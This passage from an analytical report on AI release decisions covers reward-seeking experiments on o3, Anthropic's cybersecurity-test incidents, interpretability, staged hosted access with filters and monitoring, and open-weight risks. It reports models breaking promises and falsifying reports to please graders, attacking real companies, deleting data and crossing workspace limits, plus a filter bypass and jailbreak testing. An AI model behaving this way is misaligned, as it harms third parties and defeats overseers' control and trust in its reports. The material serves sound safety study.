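A good test score can also mislead because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often decides which answers earn a reward. The model may learn to work out what the grader will reward instead of learning to do what the developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act identically, so no ordinary test can distinguish them.

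*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They began with choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. For each belief, they had an AI write roughly 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then uses the style it was taught its grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

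The design requires the parties to have opposing preferences. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties shared it, so a model that switched to single quotation marks might have been trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test.

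Researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The model became more likely to side with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership as the run progressed. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, such as users and the leadership, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little between early and late versions.

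A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues ran each condition about 300 times on an early and a late version of the model.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
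|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is even larger when measured in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Learning that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break a promise, and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. The pattern recurred in a second experiment, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report.

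The method passed some useful checks. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party, and the measurement identified that party in most cases, though it often failed for the model trained to please users. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Learning to cheat had raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. But the evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning may also have changed the model in unintended ways. The versions had no safety training, so 87% is not an estimate for any model that OpenAI released.

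The 9% matters as much as the 87% for a release decision. A reviewer who tested both versions only when the models believed that graders reward honesty would have found the later one more honest, with 9% broken promises compared with 24%, and would have approved it even though its honesty depended far more on what it believed about its graders. A lab should therefore report how much its results change when the model's beliefs about grading change. A small difference would be reassuring only if the lab had also shown that the method worked on that model, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results.

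### Records of real work and four break-ins

Records of internal use have an advantage over invented tests because the tasks are real, often last for hours, and go wrong in ways nobody planned. A lab could use these records to establish how often a model exceeds its permissions in work like that of its future users. The records can mislead if outsiders would use the model differently from staff, or if the people searching them miss incidents.

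Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, resulted from a search of about 141,000 records in which a model might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. In August the company found a fourth incident in records that search had not covered. It then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that a first filter had picked out, and found nothing else as severe. In September Anthropic published an alignment assessment of the four incidents.

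All four began in exercises built by an outside company, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off its safeguards against hacking, which is standard for such tests.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its target |
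|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | It repeatedly called the internet simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It called the internet a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and deleted user data | It recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
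| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine, after trying to abandon the task | It treated the machine as part of the exercise |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to reckless persistence in finishing the task.

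To test this diagnosis, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet kept it from publishing the software by its original route.

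Opus 4.7 behaved the same when a record confirmed that its target was an established business. However, a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Clear statements of what is permitted would therefore protect people who use Opus 4.7 much better than warnings about real-world harm.

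Written rules may still become less effective over a long task. A reminder about permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came just before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The incident lasted for nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule in the opening instructions might have done little.

A lab needs replays or many similar cases to estimate how often a model will behave a certain way, because a single record shows only what happened once. The internal research model stopped after recognising a real company, which makes it seem the most careful of the four models. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so a reviewer who read only the original record would have overestimated how reliably it stops.

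Anthropic's tests before release gave no indication of behaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since built one. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Progress has been uneven, since the older Opus 4.6 did so in only 21%. In every harmful run, the model treated something about the situation as fake. This time it was right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real systems.

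The company also doesn't know how often users create such conditions, and that frequency matters more for release than the exact percentage. If Mythos 5 overreached in 82% of situations like this exercise and never elsewhere, those situations would have to arise less than once in 82,000 tasks to keep it within the illustrative limit of one overreach in 100,000. At Mythos 5.1's rate of 33%, they could arise about once in 33,000 tasks. A lab could estimate the frequency before release by counting the tasks in its own records that nobody could finish within the rules.

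Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for break-ins, but less so for the persistence behind them. In simulated software and data jobs that a model couldn't finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its workspace, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The configuration error also doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

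Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents independently, with access to additional records and to employees who may share confidential information. An outside reviewer of any release would need similar access, because a developer's first explanation may prove wrong on closer study.

### Looking inside the model

A model computes its answers using layers of units called neurons. Each neuron uses the model's weights to combine the numbers it receives into a new number, its activation, which it passes on. Interpretability researchers try to explain the model's behaviour by studying these activations. If they succeeded completely, a reviewer could learn whether a model behaves well for the reasons its developers intended, and what it would do in untested situations.

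An individual neuron is hard to interpret if it responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have also built tools to find patterns spread across many neurons. If most neurons turned out to have one main function, cataloguing the parts of a model would be much easier.

Predicting the model's behaviour would require more than knowing what individual neurons do. If a decision depended on 20 neurons, and each independently had a 90% chance of having one main function, there would be only a 12% chance that all 20 did. Researchers also infer a neuron's function from the inputs they have examined, and it may do something else with other inputs. Even a complete catalogue of these functions would not show how the neurons work together. A reviewer might find a neuron that responds to the idea of permission and still not know whether the model will wait for permission when a deadline is close.

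Anthropic's study of its incidents illustrates what the tools can contribute. One of them turns a model's activations into a written explanation. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these the tool found signs that the model represented the environment as real. That would fit the diagnosis of biased reasoning, but Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence because the tool's explanations sometimes contain invented claims. Its researchers put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, partly because they have more experience interpreting them. They also ran this analysis after the incident, when they already knew what to look for.

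Interpretability gives stronger evidence when researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect. Højmark and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they suppressed it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is evidence that the representation influenced behaviour, which a correlation alone would not establish. A reviewer still could not infer from this result what the model would do in a hospital.

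At present, a reviewer can use interpretability to find new things to test and to question a model's account of itself, but not to predict how the model will behave across new settings. A lab could try to change that by recording predictions in advance, as with capability tests. It would use the model's internals to predict how the model will act in unfamiliar situations, and outsiders would then run those tests. If the predictions were consistently better than those based on behavioural tests alone, the method would deserve real weight in a release decision.

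### Tracing behaviour back to training

A lab that knows why a model behaves in a certain way can make a better guess about where else the behaviour will appear. The clearest way to find out why is to train two versions that differ in one respect and compare them. Anthropic nearly did this with Mythos 5. It trained one version on some impossible exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these out of the other version's training but also added a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so either change could have caused a difference in behaviour.

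Anthropic suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it. It later went back to a version saved midway through training and gave it a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released one. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

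In this ordinary release decision, people weighed a visible gain in usefulness against a loss too small for the tests to confirm. Such a loss can still be important. If one version misbehaves in 5% of 200 runs and the next in 8%, the difference could easily be due to chance, but misbehaviour may really have risen by more than half. Before comparing two versions, the lab should work out how large a decline in behaviour its tests could detect. If the tests would miss a decline that matters, the lab needs more runs before it can treat "no significant difference" as reassuring.

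Training records can also give an incomplete explanation of a model's behavior. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for several models, but the rate didn't rise during training or reliably match how the finished models behaved. The company found no single root cause, but it suspects that rewarding models for exploiting flawed exercises contributed to their boundary-crossing. An earlier experiment supports this. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit such flaws attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of test runs, while no production model did so in the same test.

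### Learning from use or getting it right first

Researchers disagree about how much evidence of these kinds can show. Some think people learn how a model behaves mainly by using it under supervision and correcting the faults they find. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay by Sam Altman for OpenAI, makes this case and favours deploying models gradually and learning quickly from mistakes. The incidents give this view some support. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults before the severe cases occurred. It then added tests, repaired its training exercises and measured lower rates of the faults in newer models. Without long tasks on real systems, it might not have learned how serious the faults were.

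Others argue that this process will eventually fail. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, because once a model is capable enough to kill everyone, nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. On this view, good behaviour in weaker models is poor evidence of how stronger ones will behave, since a model that would seize control if it could has no reason to try before it is strong enough. Højmark and colleagues describe a more modest version of the problem, in which, while a grader is present, a model that seeks the grader's approval acts just like one that shares its developers' aims.

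Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky that year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano accepted that some failures may allow no second attempt, but argued that people can still learn a great deal beforehand by studying similar failures in weaker models. They therefore disagree mostly about whether lessons from weaker, supervised models still apply to stronger ones that could escape correction.

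How models behave as their capability and supervision change would be more informative than a long record of good behaviour, which can't settle the disagreement because both sides expect it from models that are still weak or closely supervised. Advocates of learning from use should expect serious faults to appear first in mild forms, and repairs to hold in situations the lab didn't train for, including those with no sign that anyone is scoring the model. They should also be able to predict the next model's behaviour from the last one's. Yudkowsky's argument would look stronger if faults the lab thought it had fixed returned in a new model, or if the gap between graded and ungraded behaviour kept growing with capability even after safety training.

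The evidence so far is mixed. Newer Claude models take severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but Anthropic measured this in simulations that the models often recognised as simulations. Reward-seeking rose over o3's training, which supports the pessimists, but this comes from one run without safety training. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor despite being more capable, although OpenAI caught the decline in testing before release.

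A reviewer can act without resolving the dispute, because it matters most when a failure would be irreversible. If capability tests give good reason to think the worst outcome is a deleted database or a stolen password, supervised use is a reasonable way to learn, provided that the lab keeps records and can withdraw the model. If the tests can't rule out an irreversible loss of control, the lab can't count on learning from its mistakes, even when only its own staff use the model. It would then need evidence that good behaviour persists in stronger models and without supervision, and no current method provides that.

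## Opening hosted access in stages

A lab that wants to learn from supervised use has to stay in control of the model while people use it. It has six main safeguards for this: vetting users, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring use over time, closing accounts, and guarding the weights. They fail in different ways, so the lab needs to test each one as well as the whole system.

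### Six safeguards and their tests

Staff vet applicants by checking who they are, whom they work for and why they want the model. The lab can test these checks by hiring people to apply with false credentials and counting how many are approved. It should also monitor accounts after approval, because anyone who steals a biologist's account gets the biologist's permissions.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down certain requests. Testers send it dangerous requests, some disguised, and count how often it helps. They also need to send harmless requests that look similar, such as a nurse's question about a poison, because a model that refused everything would pass the first test.

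Filters, which engineers call classifiers, are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. According to SC Media, the hacking filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 works in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and the second makes the final decision on whatever the first flags. This can save computing power and reduce false alarms, but the second stage never checks an attack that the first one misses. If each stage caught 99% of the attacks that reached it, the two together would stop about 98%.

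An attacker can also split a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions that each pass the filter. Monitoring means searching stored conversations for such sets of questions. To test the monitoring, the lab's own testers stage misuse among ordinary traffic without warning the monitoring staff, and record how many attempts the staff find and how quickly.

Monitoring of this kind needs records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that all traffic be stored for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who could previously refuse. In September it announced a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* adds that eligible customers could use the model with no stored records until that system was ready. A hospital has good reasons to want no stored records, but for those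 customers Anthropic temporarily gave up record-keeping that it had described in June as part of its defence.

A lab can run a drill to measure how long it takes to cut off a user, then check whether that person can return under another name. Companies that copy models through their outputs sometimes use thousands of fake accounts, so closing one may achieve little. Weight security matters most, because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without any filter. To test that security, the lab can hire people to try to steal a dummy file the size of the weights, and let some of them start with an ordinary employee's access.

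### What Fable 5's filters stopped, and what they cost

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. When a filter flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets the model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent harmful hacking requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and the model complied with none of them.

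The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. This is the most informative of these results because a skilled team was still making progress when its time ran out. Anthropic says that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch them before they are widely used. It also reported that the filters kept the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Nobody in that test tried to get round the filters, so it measures which topics they cover and provides little evidence of how well they resist attack.

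Within days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the filters. The researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the marginal risk was small. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it, since most of those models are public. Amazon's finding is compatible with the earlier tests, in which people looked for a universal method rather than a narrow one.

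Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but this is little evidence that it will block the next technique. The new filter also interrupts more harmless coding work. At launch, Fable 5's filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, which could mean nearly 50,000 in every million. If one session in 100,000 is a real attack, at most ten of those interruptions stop an attacker. If a lab closed an account at every flag, almost all the people it banned would therefore be ordinary users. Passing the flagged request to a weaker model is a much better response.

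The safeguards also affect some users more than the average suggests. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic had no narrower filter it trusted and thought that building one first would delay access for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these interruptions by about 85%, mostly for health and classroom questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

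In September, the hacking filters in Anthropic's coding tool made about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of that drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them. To show that a filter has become more accurate, a lab should test the old and new versions on the same set of harmless and harmful requests.

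At first, Fable 5 limited its help with developing frontier language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, the company made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden restrictions also make user reports and outside tests less reliable, because users can't report a mistaken restriction they don't know about, and a tester may mistake a restricted answer for the model's best.

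### Mythos, from fifty organisations to everyone

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. Worried about fake news and spam, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was releasing the weights, so it could not undo any step, and two outside researchers had already published a replica of the largest version in August. A lab that hosts its model can change who uses it and which safeguards are on, and can later reverse either change.

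Anthropic took this staged approach with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not make the model generally available, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Under the plan in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic would instead give access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

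Good evidence supported the restriction. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic could lift the restriction at any time if the danger turned out to be smaller than it looked.

The size of the jump became clearer in June, when Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Earlier findings that the two models were equal often relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

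Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

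An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can do a lot by finding and fixing flaws. The September rule fits this evidence well because it lets the public use the skill that other models already had and withholds the one that improved sharply. But Epoch AI's review appeared two days after the general release, so it could not have informed that release.

In a progress report on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. On 2 June, when it admitted about 150 more organisations, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the whole process had taken less than three months.

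Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking them. But Anthropic had not announced a passing score in advance, and it did not explain in either June announcement what changed in that week. This step, more than any other, needed a written safety case that outsiders could examine.

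Defenders had not finished fixing flaws either. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic, which was scanning open-source projects itself, had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and organisations that maintain them, who had patched 75. Researchers conventionally give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but Fable 5 came out 63 days after Glasswing began. The organisations admitted on 2 June had at most a week before the release. Attackers could still use most of the known open-source flaws, so the safety of the general release depended on the filters.

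Fable 5 stayed online for three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, after the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same model with its hacking filters lifted for Glasswing partners. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and his published log shows his access ending at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026). The service returned on 1 July with the new filter, after US government testers had examined the old and new safeguards.

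Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that no company could release a new model if a narrow finding were enough for a recall. The company was defending its own product, but nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

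On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 for everyone and Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply through a cybersecurity or life sciences programme. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they are one model with different safeguards, an arrangement that began with Fable 5. Five months of public use had taught the company a lot about false alarms, but the underlying model had also become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of complete simulated attacks, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, the company's everyday model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off.

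Even if a filter misses the same share of attacks on Fable 5.2 as on Fable 5, each miss now gives the attacker more help, so the June tests of Fable 5 cannot by themselves justify opening access to Fable 5.2.

### A plan with numbers

A lab can avoid some of these problems by writing down its stages before the first user gets access. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and a lab should replace them with ones based on its own tests.

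| Stage | Users admitted | Minimum time | What the lab must observe before widening | What triggers a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 vetted organisations, 1,000 people | 8 weeks | Staff catch 45 of 50 staged misuses; a drill ends all access within an hour | Someone outside the 50 gets in, or weights may have left the lab |
| Wider vetted access | 500 organisations, 20,000 people | 13 weeks | No unauthorised action in 300,000 logged tasks; outside specialists spend 2,000 hours and find no broad way past the filters | A bypass gives dangerous help that existing tools do not |
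| Limited public access | 1 million people, filters on | 13 weeks | Staff catch 45 of 50 staged misuses again, now among public traffic; filters interrupt fewer than 2% of harmless sessions | A broad bypass is circulating, or alerts wait more than a day for review |
| General access | Anyone, filters on | Review every 3 months | Every earlier test still passes | Any trigger above, or a new version without new tests |

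Thirteen weeks is slightly longer than the 90 days that developers usually get to fix a flaw. By the rule of three, 300,000 tasks without an unauthorised action support a claim that the model takes fewer than one such action per 100,000 tasks. A model that averages half that rate, or one in 200,000, would still fail this test more than three times out of four, so a lab might prefer to run more tasks and allow a few unauthorised actions.

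The minimum times prevent commercial pressure from shortening a stage, but the lab should never move to the next stage only because enough time has passed. It should also be able to halt access partly or completely. It might stop admitting users, send a whole topic to a weaker model, suspend one group, or switch the model off. The engineer on duty should be able to take the first two steps without asking anyone, because a false alarm would do little harm. Before restarting, the lab should ask whoever found the fault to test the repair.

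### Why quiet weeks are weak evidence

If staff see no serious misuse during the pilot, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to notice any. If λ is the expected number of serious misuses in a stage, and monitoring detects each with probability d, the chance of detecting none is e^(−λd). Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives λ ≈ 3/d.

| Share of misuse that monitoring detects | Expected misuses that a quiet stage cannot exclude |
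|---|---|
| 90% | about 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |

If the monitoring didn't work, the lab would see no alerts even if users were misusing the model, so the plan requires tests with simulated misuse before the first stage can end and again before the third can end. Catching 45 of 50 simulated attempts is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 78% to 97%, and that range applies only to the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

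The pilot may also be quiet because it contains no attackers. If one person in 100,000 would try to cause serious harm, a random group of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, and vetting should lower that chance. A million members of the public would include about ten. The lab can therefore learn a lot about accidents from two calm months with Apple and JPMorganChase, but hardly anything about criminals. It has to learn about them from hired attackers before it opens the model to the public, and from close monitoring afterwards.

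Some harms take longer to appear than any stage lasts. An intruder may wait a year before using a newly found flaw, and someone growing a virus may need months in a laboratory. Anthropic deletes most records after 30 days, so if police uncover a plot on day 40, the company may be unable to find out who else used the same approach. A lab that expects slow harms could keep the records of flagged conversations for longer and delete the rest.

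### What withdrawal cannot undo

After a lab closes an account, a rival may still have an imitation that it trained on the model's answers, and an attacker may still have working code for a flaw that nobody has fixed. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch, and users then had to install the patch. A lab that halts a model should check its records for the systems an attacker asked about and warn the owners of those systems the same day.

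Withdrawal also hurts people who did nothing wrong. The June order cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair software, and everyone who had built Fable 5 into their work. The error message in Willison's log directed users to Opus 4.8. That is a useful precaution, and a hospital that depends on a hosted model should rehearse the switch in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A lab that could check nationality reliably might have kept the model running for some users.

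### Who gets in first

Somebody has to choose the first 50 organisations, and those chosen get an advantage. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, described Glasswing in April as limited to "a few major technology companies". Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may have helped them against smaller competitors as well as against hackers. According to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and all those named, including France, India, Japan and South Korea, are friendly to the United States. When Mythos 5.1 arrived in September, only US organisations could use it at first, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the US government.

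Anthropic has a reasonable defence of its choices. It estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people, many of whom live in countries with no partner. Making everyone wait equally would not have been neutral, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, and every flaw fixed before then protects everyone who uses the affected software.

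This justifies an early stage, but not letting the lab choose participants privately. The lab could publish its criteria and the number of applicants it turned down, reserve places for public bodies in poorer countries, and set a date for early access to end. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind, and that body could also choose the participants.

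Organisations without access to the model can still receive its results. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and sent the maintainers its findings. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they didn't have enough people to write the patches. Besides the credits worth up to $100 million, Anthropic had given $4 million to open-source security organisations.

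## Handing over the model weights

A lab that hosts a model can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. Four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the old copies would still have worked.

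Refusal training is the only one of a host's safeguards that goes with the weights, and the new holder can train it away. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make doing so laborious.

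The lab also has to allow for training methods that nobody has invented yet. A year's progress in reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o, and anyone with GPT-4o's weights could have tried the same. Ivanov estimates that the scores of open models with equally good pretraining rise by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a safety case meant to hold for two years should allow for a gain of about 14 points. The true figure could be quite different, because Ivanov compared separate models and didn't upgrade an old one.

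For these reasons, Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to set their warning levels lower than developers who host their models would. OpenAI did something similar in 2025. In July it released ChatGPT Agent as a hosted service and treated it as "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model might give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Before publishing gpt-oss in August, it tested whether hostile retraining could bring that model up to the same level.

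Tse and colleagues apply this caution to misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is hard to accept after the break-ins of 2026. If Mythos 5 had been open-weight, Anthropic's later fixes would have reached only the users who chose to install them.

### A licensed copy or a public one

In a lab owned by several states, the first requests for weights will probably come from its own members. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers how members could get access in a proposed partnership where the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. The partnership could host a model centrally and let users in every member country query it. Alternatively, it could transfer the weights securely to licensed companies or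 public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer hosted access there. Local copies would respond faster and could run more efficiently. Neither arrangement is an open-weight release, because the public never receives the weights.

Belfield compares the licensed transfer to a central plant that enriches uranium to a low level and ships it to power stations. An international agency would inspect the licence holders, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors, to prevent them from copying the model or fine-tuning it in dangerous ways. Inspectors can measure uranium and notice when some is missing, but a holder who secretly copies the weights still has the original, so a count of the files would not reveal the copy. Low-enriched uranium also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas fine-tuning takes far less equipment than the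 original training did. The comparison would work better if the lab handed over a weaker model than the one it kept.

If each holder has a 1% chance of losing the weights in any year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among 20 holders is 18% within a year and 45% within three years. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The third level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but a lab needs the fourth or fifth to resist a determined state. At government sites with such security, staff may have to disclose their finances, leave their phones outside and work in windowless rooms. A national laboratory that handles nuclear secrets could manage this, but most health ministries could not.

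Licence terms have some force against a state that wants to stay in the arrangement. Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on compliance with international safeguards, so a government that broke the rules could lose that access. Someone who stole the weights would have no such access to lose.

Engineers have looked for ways to let a holder run a model without fully possessing it. In a split deployment, the holder's computers run most of the model and the lab's server runs the rest, so the lab can stop the model by switching off its server. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part and that constant communication between the machines slows the model down. Hardware locking, which ties a model to approved chips, needs specialised equipment. Encryption that lets a computer run a model without decrypting it so far works only on models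 with tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion.

The lab could also put a different hidden mark in each holder's copy to trace a leaked file to its source. This would give holders a reason to be careful, though it wouldn't retrieve the file. Researchers still struggle to make such marks both hard to notice and hard to remove.

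### Retraining a model for misuse

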